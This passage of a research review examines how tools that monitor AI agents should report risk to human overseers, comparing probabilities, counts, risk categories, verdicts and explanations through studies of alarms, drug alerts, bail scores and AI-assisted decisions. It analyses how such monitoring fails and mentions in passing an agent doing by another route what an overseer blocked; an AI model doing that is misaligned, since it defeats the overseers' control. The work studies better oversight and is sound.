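Most people find this version hard. The counts are easier because they already include the base rate, so nobody has to multiply by it.

Counts can still mislead if they leave out the base rate, meaning the share of all actions that are harmful. A developer might correctly write that the tool flags "900 of every 1,000 harmful actions and 10 of every 1,000 harmless ones", but a reader who compared 900 with 10 would conclude that 99% of flags are right.

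McDowell and Jacobs (2016), in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?*, combined twenty years of experiments on problems like this one. On average, only about 4% of people solved them with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, a large improvement that still left three-quarters of people with the wrong answer. Weber, Binder and Krauss, in the collection *Judgment and Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Mandel, Navarrete and colleagues, 2019), looked at why and found that many people converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities, then got stuck on the harder calculation.

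The benefit also depends on the task and the reader. Pictures and simpler wording help with both formats, and people who are good with numbers tend to gain more from natural frequencies. The simplest version for an overseer would be for the tool to do the calculation in advance and report that "about 8 in 100 flags like this one are right".

The case for natural frequencies is therefore strongest when people have to combine several numbers, as they do when judging how much to trust a verdict. A calibrated score doesn't require that calculation. Changing "4%" to "40 of 1,000 such actions" may still help an overseer picture the risk, but the experiments on flags and base rates don't show that it would improve the decision. Research on health risks hasn't settled the question either, because most of the evidence on presenting a single probability is weak.

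The word "such" also needs a definition. The tool might have counted all deletions, only deletions of old backups, or only deletions by this agent, and the figure could be very different for each.

### Categories from risk matrices

Many organizations use a risk matrix to combine probability and severity into a single category. The matrix is a table with levels of probability along one side, levels of severity along the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. An oversight tool that reports "medium risk" might use one.

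*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) analyzed risk matrices mathematically. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare less than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks, because very different risks often get the same rating. A matrix can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

Suppose a tool considers probabilities from 0% to 100% and losses of up to 1,000 minutes, and divides each scale in the middle. It rates an action "low" if both values are in the lower half, "medium" if one is in the upper half and "high" if both are. Here are three possible actions:

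| Action | Probability of harm | Loss if harm occurs | Average loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65% | 100 minutes | 65 minutes | Medium |
| B | 40% | 350 minutes | 140 minutes | Low |
| C | 10% | 650 minutes | 65 minutes | Medium |

Action B has more than twice the average loss of the others but the lowest rating. An overseer who reviewed the "medium" actions first would leave Action B until last, and would do better on average by choosing the order at random.

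This result occurs because the more severe the possible loss from each of the three actions, the less likely it is. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains Cox's proof, notes that a random ranking beats the matrix when probability and severity are negatively correlated in this way. Agents' actions may often follow this pattern, since developers work hardest to prevent the most damaging mistakes. But the correlation is unlikely to be as neat as in the table, and a matrix with more levels would make smaller errors.

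Cox also points out that different people can give the same risk opposite ratings, because each must decide how to classify an uncertain loss. Deleting a backup might cause no loss or a loss of 600 minutes, and one person might rate its severity by the likely outcome and another by the worst.

These results are mathematical and don't show how people use the ratings. A person who knows the details might correct a bad rating, and shared categories may help a team talk about priorities. But a tool that already has a calibrated probability and an estimate of the loss can multiply them and sort a queue by the result, and converting both to categories first only makes the order worse.

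### Reports on the risk of violence

Psychologists and psychiatrists often assess whether a patient or offender is likely to become violent, and someone else then decides whether to release the person. This is probably the closest parallel to an oversight tool's report, because false alarms and missed dangers are both harmful and the decision-maker depends on someone else's assessment. According to *Communicating violence risk*, a University of Alabama study of judges, researchers in this field recognized in the 1990s that even the most accurate assessment can't help a court unless the expert communicates it clearly.

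The formats are similar too. An expert can give a probability of violence, which corresponds to a score, or a category such as "high risk", which corresponds to a verdict. The expert can also list the risk factors present in the case. Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability* explains that some assessment tools, such as the HCR-20, use such factors and give no numerical estimate. A list of factors is closer to an evidence display than to a cited rule, because it contains facts about the person but no rule they have broken.

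In 1996, John Monahan and Henry Steadman suggested that experts on violence learn from weather warnings, which combine a risk category with instructions on how to respond. In *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, but only 21% refused when they read that similar patients had a 20% chance of doing so.

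The two reports contain the same information, so the wording alone roughly doubled the share of refusals. Slovic and colleagues attribute this to the frightening images that counts evoke. Twenty violent people are easier to picture than a 20% chance. An oversight tool could probably get overseers to stop more actions by reporting risk as counts, but they wouldn't necessarily stop the right ones.

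The response scale also affected clinicians' own estimates. When the scale offered more room for small probabilities, they judged the same patients less likely to do harm. Training in making such judgments didn't remove the effect. Developers who use human estimates to set thresholds or label data could therefore get different values just by changing the response scale.

Large numbers can be misleading too. According to Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders*, most people consider a risk of 1,286 out of 10,000 worse than one of 24.14 out of 100, although the second is almost twice as high. A tool that reports counts should therefore use the same total every time, such as 1,000 actions.

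Laypeople seem to respond more strongly to labels than to statistics. Varela and colleagues showed prospective jurors a low or high score on the Static-99R, a tool for estimating whether a sexual offender will reoffend. They described the risk as a category, as a comparison with other offenders, or as the reoffending rate of a sample of similar people. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* concludes that laypeople were more receptive to a label that interpreted the result than to the statistics.

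One reason may be that a percentage doesn't show people what is normal. An overseer who reads "4% chance of harm" might consider that negligible, but if only 0.1% of all actions are harmful, this one is forty times as risky as the average. The label "high risk" conveys that immediately. A tool could keep the number and add the comparison, although "forty times the average" might alarm an overseer whose threshold is 10%.

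Because labels influence readers, their definitions matter. Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues (2017), in *Communicating the Results of Criterion Referenced Prediction Measures*, set out principles for risk labels and used them to create new categories for the Static-99R. It is unclear whether Varela and colleagues' result generalizes. *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message* adapted their experiment and attributes differences in perceived risk to the offender's risk level and the reader's personality. Its full title doesn't mention the format.

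Few of these experiments could test whether people made good decisions. *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication* came closer than most. The researchers asked 442 students to recommend security levels for two offenders whose risk differed by one category, and counted a decision as effective if the riskier offender got the higher level. Students who were worse with numbers distinguished between the offenders most clearly when they saw a bar graph of the probabilities. This is a sensible test of ranking, but students could pass it by giving both offenders far too much or far too little security.

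There is even less evidence about lists of risk factors. Surveys by the forensic psychologist Kirk Heilbrun and colleagues found that clinicians most valued reports that identified a person's risk factors and recommended ways to reduce the risk. These surveys measured preferences, and the clinicians were trained to interpret the factors. *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?* compared a number, a category and a risk-management plan in its first experiment, with 103 participants, but measured how dangerous people thought the defendant was. *Communicating violence risk during testimony* went further and asked 155 former jurors about sentencing and release. Because the defendant was hypothetical, no outcome could show which decisions were right.

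Public Safety Canada reports that the most accurate messages expressed a risk in several ways, such as a category with a probability and a graph. Similarly, in the experiments on climate reports and road salting, people did best with a number alongside a word or recommendation. The argument for adding facts or a cited rule depends more on people being able to check them. The violence-risk experiments didn't test this, because jurors couldn't investigate the defendant themselves.

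## Studies of alarms, clinical alerts and court risk scores

Most experiments on risk communication give people only a few messages. But an overseer gets reports from the same tool every day, and each report can affect how they treat the next. Someone who has stopped forty deletions and found them all harmless may approve the next one without reading the report. Pilots, doctors and judges have used alarms and risk scores for much longer than people have overseen AI agents, and researchers have recorded how people in such jobs respond.

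### Alarms that are often false

Psychologists call the tendency to ignore an alarm after many false ones the cry-wolf effect. In 1995, Bliss and colleagues measured it in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*. They interrupted 138 students with alarms during a demanding task. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true (25%, 50% or 75%) and how urgent the alarms seemed, using green, yellow and red lights with matching sounds. About 90% of the students answered alarms at a rate close to the share that were true, a behavior called probability matching. If a quarter of the alarms were true, they tended to answer about a quarter of them.

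Matching is a poor strategy if all the alarms look the same. Suppose 25 of 100 flagged deletions are harmful, and the overseer would lose 45 minutes to a wrong deletion and 5 to a needless stop. Stopping all 100 would waste 375 minutes. Stopping a random 25 would waste about 940, because on average about 19 harmful deletions would go ahead. Overseers can usually do better than chance by reading the command, but they may not learn much from it.

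In four laboratory experiments with 256 participants, most people left many alarms unanswered when they had no way to check them and no more than half were true. This happened much less when people could get information about whether an alarm was valid. The improvement depended on how busy they were with other tasks, but not on how much effort the check took. This is encouraging for cited rules, because "no other copy found" gives the overseer something to check. However, a search for other copies may not settle whether one exists, and an employee with other work to do may skip it.

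The overseer also has to decide whether to look at a report, and a well-written reason can't help if the overseer dismisses the report before reading it. Clark and Bustamante studied this decision separately because people who monitor cockpits and control rooms first choose whether to acknowledge an alarm and search for more information, and then choose what to do about it.

### Alarms with several levels

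One remedy is to divide alarms into levels according to how likely they are to be true, so that the verdict keeps some of the information in the score. Robert Sorkin and colleagues proposed such "likelihood alarms" in 1988. *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening* tested alarms for subway luggage checks, using four levels: "danger", "warning", "possible-safe" and "safe".

Suppose 30 of the 100 flagged deletions are now marked red and 70 yellow, and that 20 of the red ones but only 5 of the yellow ones are harmful. The overseer who stands to lose 45 minutes to each harmful deletion should stop the red ones and allow the yellow ones, which cuts the total time lost from 375 minutes to 275. An overseer who stands to lose 600 minutes should still stop both, because allowing the yellow ones would lose 3,000 minutes, while stopping them would waste only 325. Whether it is sensible to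 ignore yellow flags therefore depends on how much time the overseer stands to lose.

Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk write in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that earlier research showed alarms with three levels can guide people's responses and make their decisions more accurate than a single alarm does. They then compared three levels with four. A fourth level adds information, but people may simplify by treating the two lower levels alike and the two upper levels alike, which would make the four-level alarm work like a single alarm with a high threshold.

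Graded alarms also don't help in every situation. In later experiments, people could check each alarm, and the researchers made checking more costly. They expected the levels to help people decide which alarms were worth checking, but graded alarms had no benefit over single-level ones. Designers of oversight tools therefore can't assume that replacing "ask" with "medium risk" and "high risk" will improve decisions.

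### Drug-interaction alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug, hospital software often checks it against the patient's other drugs and warns about dangerous combinations. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* explains that these alerts describe the interaction and its possible harms, and often recommend monitoring the patient, changing the dose or stopping a drug. The alerts resemble a cited rule with advice attached, but doctors override up to 90% of them.

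Many of these overrides are correct. *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* found that only one alert in eleven justified action before the patient's next regular visit. The doctor was already dealing with the others, or they were irrelevant to that patient. A high override rate may therefore mean that doctors are ignoring useful warnings or rightly dismissing bad ones. In the cases that did justify action, the doctor had not acted, and the researchers didn't know why.

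The word "override" can be misleading too. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 7,098 alerts at a Saudi hospital, of which doctors overrode 92.2%. The most common reasons were that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). So in about 60% of overrides, doctors said they were following the alert's advice while still prescribing the drug, though their stated reasons don't prove that they did. A company could make a similar mistake if it counted every approval of a flagged agent action as an ignored warning, because an employee warned about deleting a backup might copy it before approving the deletion.

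Drug alerts also show that a cited rule can be accurate but of little use. Two drugs may interact, but the doctor often knows this already and needs to know whether it matters for this patient. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* analyzed 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. Some false alarms occurred because the software searched too wide a time window for interacting drugs or left out facts about the patient, such as the QTc, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity that helps show whether certain drugs are dangerous.

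Pharmacists at the hospital reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. Doctors accepted 79.2% of those recommendations, a far higher share than they accepted of the alerts. But the pharmacists had picked out the cases that deserved attention, so the comparison doesn't show that doctors prefer advice from a person.

Almost half of the alerts (49.8%) came from one combination, two types of blood thinner. An auditor can find a pattern like this more easily when each alert names its rule than when the log contains only scores. If most alerts for that combination were false alarms, rewriting a single rule could remove a large share of the interruptions.

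### Sorting drug alerts by severity

The best-known evidence for severity levels comes from Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009). *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* compared past alerts from hospitals that sorted them by severity with past alerts from hospitals that didn't. Clinicians accepted 100% of the most severe alerts where the software sorted them and 34% where it didn't, according to the summary in *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review*.

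The study doesn't show that the label caused the whole difference, because the researchers didn't assign hospitals to a format at random and other differences between the hospitals may have mattered. Acceptance would also be exactly 100% if the software refused to let clinicians continue. That would stop harmful prescriptions, but the acceptance rate wouldn't show whether clinicians found the label convincing.

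Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week* contrasts Paterno and colleagues' findings with a study in which clinicians accepted severe alerts barely more often than milder ones. They were especially likely to override an alert if the patient had taken the drug before. Clinicians at the teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, so a strong label doesn't guarantee a response. Such a label probably works better if most of the alerts that carry it are in fact severe.

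Experts also disagree on what the labels should mean. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support* found no consensus on how many severity levels to use or what to call them. The US Veterans Administration uses "critical" and "significant", while other researchers have suggested five categories. One expert argued that an interaction should count as more severe if an easy alternative to the drug exists. An easy alternative lowers the threshold for stopping the prescription, but it doesn't make the interaction more harmful. A doctor who saw only "severe" couldn't tell whether the label reflected the harm or the availability of an alternative.

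*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends a universal system for classifying severity and less intrusive alerts for minor interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) describes an urban medical center that stopped showing alerts for interactions below "severe". The share of orders that triggered any medication alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, which meant about 22,600 fewer interrupted orders in five months. The study measured alerts and how often clinicians accepted them, so it doesn't show whether removing the alerts led to any harm.

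### What judges and call screeners see

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide whether to release people before trial and how to sentence them. Some child-protection agencies use such scores to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The table shows what people saw in four places that researchers have studied in detail.

| Decision | Number | Category or recommendation | Supporting facts |
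|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in Dane County, Wisconsin | Two scores from 1 to 6 | A flag for violence and a recommendation on bail | Criminal history and age on the same printout |
| Bail in Kentucky | None | Low, moderate or high risk; from June 2011, also a recommendation for low and moderate risk | A court officer's account of the case by phone |
| Sentencing in Virginia | Available on a later page | A tick-box recommending an alternative to jail or prison | Worksheets behind the cover page |
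| Child-protection calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | One score from 1 to 20 | For the highest-risk cases, "mandatory screen-in" | None with the score, but full records in another system |

A score of 5 out of 6 means a higher risk than 4, but none of the numbers is a probability, so the judge has to guess how much higher the risk is.

### A randomized trial of bail scores

Dane County uses the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which rates the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff gave the judge the PSA printout only if the case number was even. The judge then chose between a signature bond, which releases the person on a promise to return, and cash bail, which requires a payment. The judge always had a police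 officer's account of the incident, and sometimes learned about the person's job and family from the defense lawyer.

In the first 1,891 cases, the judge gave 705 signature bonds with the PSA and 705 without it, about three-quarters of each group, though who received them shifted slightly. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues found in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) that decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw it and 69.9% when the judge didn't. The extra agreement didn't make the decisions significantly more accurate.

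The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), were similar. Among people who scored 5 for the risk of a new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58% when it wasn't. But 28% of all people in the PSA group committed a new crime, against 27% of the others, which was not a statistically significant difference. Missed court dates and days in jail didn't differ significantly either.

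Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The scores barely separated people who would miss court from those who wouldn't, and bail seemed to change the behavior of only about 5% of people. If they are right, no change to the printout could have improved these outcomes much. An oversight tool would have the same problem if it ranked actions poorly, or if the agent found another way to do what the overseer had blocked.

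The trial can't show which part of the printout influenced the judge, because the judge received either the scores, recommendation and supporting facts together or none of them. The recommendation did matter in at least one case reported by the Associated Press (2019). A court commissioner thought it was a close call whether to release a man who had missed a court date and had three pending cases. He decided to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment", which meant a signature bond.

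### What a recommendation adds to a risk level

Kentucky provides better evidence about format, because judges there already had access to a risk level when the state added a recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied about 131,000 bail decisions from 2011 to 2013. The risk tool gave each person 0 to 24 points, and a court officer told the judge only whether the risk was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. The scoring method stayed the same.

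Releases without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, for low- and moderate-risk cases. There was no similar rise for high-risk cases, which had no recommendation.

Albright also compared people just above and below the boundary between moderate and high risk. Before the law, people just below the boundary were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be released without money bail, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high" and because fewer of them had felony records. After the law, the gap was 12.7 points. The additional 6.2 points are the estimated effect of the recommendation, an increase of about 40% over the 16% release rate on the high-risk side.

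The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional until then, and this complicates the estimate of the recommendation's effect. Albright estimates that judges had already used the risk level in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other cases, the recommendation increased releases without money bail by 30% to 40% for cases near the boundary.

A judge who knew the risk level learned nothing new about the person from the recommendation, so an ideal decision-maker would have ignored it if their goals and the consequences of their mistakes stayed the same. Albright's explanation is that the recommendation made mistakes less damaging for the judge. If a released person committed a crime, the judge could point out that the state had recommended release. An "allow" label might similarly affect an overseer who already had the score, by making it easier to defend an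 approval that went wrong.

An oversight tool's label could easily have a smaller effect, because Kentucky's recommendation came from the legislature and judges who departed from it had to give a reason, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough. The study measured how often judges followed the recommendation, not whether their decisions improved. The state had set a much more lenient threshold than judges had been using. About 90% of cases qualified for the recommendation, but before the law judges had released only 32% of people without money bail. With the same risk scores, a stricter threshold might have led judges to release fewer people without money bail.

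The Intercept (2020) reports that releases without money bail in Kentucky rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that individual judges in Kentucky and Virginia varied greatly in how closely they followed the tools. An average effect measured soon after a tool's introduction may therefore be a poor guide to what a particular overseer will do a few years later.

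### A tick-box in Virginia

Virginia's risk assessment forms showed judges a recommendation more prominently than the score behind it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) describes a cover page with a box labeled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment". If an eligible person convicted of a nonviolent crime had a risk score below a cutoff, court staff or prosecutors ticked the box. To find the score, a judge had to look through the worksheets.

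People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Since the two groups had almost the same scores, the recommendation probably caused the difference. But the recommendation also let a judge choose an alternative to jail or prison without departing from the state's sentencing guidelines, which would have required a written justification. The study therefore can't separate the influence of the recommendation itself from the convenience of following it. Designers of oversight tools face the same issue whenever one answer takes a click and the other requires an explanation.

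Fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one. Overall incarceration for nonviolent crimes didn't fall, and there was no robust evidence that people committed fewer new crimes. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Virginia used a different form for people convicted of sex offenses. The form could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, but sentences became shorter on average after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low-risk result may have made it politically safer for judges to be lenient. An overseer may similarly treat the absence of a warning as a sign that an action is safe, which is risky if the tool reports only violations of written rules.

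### Why people depart from the tool

When judges reject a recommendation, they may have information the tool lacks, or they may be making a mistake. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random.

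The results differed in the Dane County trial, where the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge, deciding without the PSA, imposed it in 25%. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that automatically following the tool would have led to more unnecessary bail. For missed court dates, the judge's own decisions were clearly better if needless bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as wrongly releasing someone without bail. At lower ratios, the evidence didn't favor either. The two studies don't contradict each other, since they cover different tools and courts. Together they show that the value of human overrides depends on the tool and on how bad each kind of mistake is relative to the other.

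Some departures from a score's recommendation reflect different goals. In Virginia, young people had higher risk scores because they reoffend more often, but judges tended to be lenient with them. Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency to a long tradition of treating youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge could accept that the risk was high and still reject the recommendation. An overseer could likewise approve a risky action because the user had knowingly accepted the risk. Listing what raised the score would make such disagreements easier to recognize.

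Outside pressure also affects how people use scores. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* found that, just before the vote, judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk people. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterward, and there was little change in crimes or missed court dates. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large criminal courts, concludes that they cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive decisions. So an auditor who finds a score next to a decision in a log shouldn't assume that the score led to the decision.

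### Wrong scores on a child-protection hotline

A software error in Allegheny County let researchers study how experienced staff respond when a tool gives them the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) examined how screeners who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide whether to "screen in" a call, which means sending someone to investigate.

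The county's tool predicts whether each child will be removed from home or reported to the hotline again. It converts the predictions to a scale from 1 to 20 and shows the screener the highest score for any child in the case. If the score for removal is at least 18, the screener also sees the label "mandatory screen-in" and needs a supervisor's approval to decline an investigation. The tool gives no reasons for the score or the label.

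Screeners investigated about 45% of calls before and after the tool was introduced in August 2016, probably because the county had limited staff. But they chose different calls. They investigated 71% of the calls that met the standard for "mandatory screen-in", up from 58% before the tool. Because the score, the label and the approval requirement were introduced together, the comparison shows only their combined effect.

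The error affected some of the scores' inputs, often by replacing real values with zeros. Most scores were still correct or nearly so, but some were far too low or too high. Screeners investigated 66% of all calls that the tool labeled "mandatory screen-in", but only 57% of those labeled by mistake. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose scores should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The county opened a case for services after more than half of the investigations of these underestimated calls, compared with 15% for the others, which suggests that the screeners' extra concern was justified.

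These results don't prove that screeners noticed the errors. Screeners had listened to the call and could read the family's records, so they may have recognized a serious case without giving the score much thought. They also corrected scores that were too low more reliably than scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. Because the errors weren't assigned at random, the study can't show how many of the wrongly labeled calls screeners would have investigated without the label.

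The study does show that people can resist a wrong score when they have another source of information and know how to use it. The screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether newer staff would do as well. Similarly, an employee who has always seen a score when approving an agent's actions may never learn to judge an action, such as a deletion, without one.

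The researchers were also unsure whether showing reasons for the scores would have helped. A list of the facts behind each score might have let screeners spot the false zeros. But screeners might also have trusted the list and stopped reading the original records, which had the correct values.

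## Experiments on AI advice given with confidence, verdicts or explanations

In experiments, unlike in the hotline study, researchers can give people the same advice with and without reasons and know when the advice is wrong. In most experiments, an AI recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. Researchers can then measure overreliance (following the AI when it is wrong) separately from underreliance (rejecting it when it is right). The tasks usually have little in common with overseeing an agent, but two recent studies asked people to check the output or behavior of other AI systems.

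### Early experiments on confidence and explanations

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction and then chose whether to use the AI's instead. Some also learned how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

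Participants who saw the AI's confidence figure used its prediction more often when the figure was above 80%. Without the figure, participants used the prediction about equally often whether the AI's confidence was high or low. But showing the confidence didn't make the final predictions more accurate. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so participants learned when to doubt the AI but didn't have a better answer. An employee who learns that a tool has low confidence about a backup, but knows nothing else about the file, is in much the same position.

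In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the confidence figure with a chart showing how much each fact, such as age or occupation, had raised or lowered the AI's estimate. The chart had no detectable effect on trust or accuracy, but only nine people saw it, so this is weak evidence against explanations.

A much larger study soon gave stronger evidence. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) had 1,626 people judge whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that following it blindly wouldn't be the best strategy. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. When the AI also highlighted the words behind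 its answer, people judged 88% correctly.

Explanations didn't significantly improve overall accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly canceled out. For book reviews, however, most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help, and explanations didn't make them more likely to accept a wrong answer.

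Better explanations didn't solve the problem. Highlights chosen by a person worked no better than the AI's own. The researchers also tried showing the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but they weren't more accurate overall. Participants still liked the best version of these explanations. For beer reviews, 70% found the AI's help useful with it, compared with 57% with the confidence figure alone. A company that asks its overseers which format they find useful could easily pick one that doesn't improve their decisions.

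### When checking takes less effort

Explanations reduce overreliance in some tasks, and the results fit Fok and Weld's argument that people must be able to verify them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which an AI suggested one of four exits from a maze. Some participants also saw the AI's path drawn on the maze. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

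Drawing the path reduced overreliance on the largest mazes, which took the most effort to solve, but made no detectable difference on small and medium ones. Giving the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which participants had to trace through the maze one step at a time, was no better than giving no explanation.

The researchers then made the errors even easier to see by coloring the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. An oversight tool could similarly add "tape storage not searched" to "no other copy found". But the researchers knew where each path went wrong, while a real tool often can't identify what it has missed.

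Raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, which suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against the consequences of a mistake. An overseer who doesn't realize that a deletion could destroy the only copy of some records has little reason to check it carefully.

Newer experiments with other tasks have been less encouraging. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, although their confidence rose. The AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done better by following it more often. Confidence in their own first answers was part of the problem, since each additional point cut the odds of accepting a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. The reported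 statistics suggest that only about 27 people took part, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from explanations.

Explanations can also affect which mistakes people make. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals. Some worked alone, some received only an AI's recommendation, and some received a recommendation with a written rationale. The rationales may have led evaluators to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential. For an overseer, the equivalent mistake would be to stop a harmless but unusual action because the tool gave a convincing argument against it.

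### Using a score to route a case or showing it to a person

A tool can use a score without showing it to anyone. For example, it could send every deletion that scores above 2% to a person. The backup deletion, at 4%, would go to the employee, who could then decide based on the facts without seeing the score.

A score used for routing only needs to separate the cases that people should handle from the rest. The main danger of routing is that people never see the cases where the AI is confident but wrong. A score shown to a person also has to make sense to them, and they must combine it with what they already know.

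An experiment published by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in 2023 shows how hard it can be to use a displayed probability. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The predictions didn't improve their diagnoses on average, but information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgment, and treated the two as independent even though both were based on the same image. The researchers concluded that, because of these errors, it was usually better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to a radiologist assisted by the AI.

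This agrees with the fact-checking study by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, in which dividing the cases between people and the AI brought nearly all the benefit. But neither result rules out other kinds of help for the people who get the difficult cases.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied both questions together. The task was to check 1,918 sentences from answers Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Specially trained fact-checkers had already labeled each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

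A version of Gemini 1.5 Pro checked the sentences. It was trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, select quotes, explain its reasoning and give a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict. For example, if 20 of 33 usable runs gave the verdict "accurate", the final verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence.

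Agreement between runs was a poor guide to accuracy for the guard model that Na tested, because the model repeated its mistakes. Here, agreement matched the AI's accuracy fairly well, perhaps because the AI could search differently in each run.

Overall, the AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. Individual participants, hired online, were right 75.1% of the time, and the majority vote among those who checked the same sentence was right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%.

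The researchers therefore used the majority vote for those 280 sentences and the AI's verdict for the rest, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points to 89.3%. The gain was small because those sentences made up only 15% of the total, although people were about 11 points more accurate than the AI on them. It might be smaller on new material, since the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the result.

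A company couldn't simply copy this rule for its agents. If a tool gives a deletion a 4% chance of harm, that counts as 96% confidence that the deletion is harmless, so the rule would never send it to a person. That makes sense if allowing a harmful deletion is as bad as stopping a harmless one, but not if the overseer should stop any deletion with more than a 0.8% chance of harm. The company should instead send people the actions whose scores are close to the overseer's threshold, where further information is most likely to change the decision.

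### Nine ways to help the person

The researchers next tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it found difficult. They compared one group without help to nine groups that each saw different parts of the AI's work. All nine also received warnings that the information could be misleading. These are the average results for individual participants on the 280 sentences, where "no clear change" means no statistically significant difference from the group without help:

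| What people saw | Overall accuracy | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% (no clear change) | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% (better) | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
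| Quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% (no clear change) | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Quotes, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% (better) | Worse |
| Two other versions without a verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
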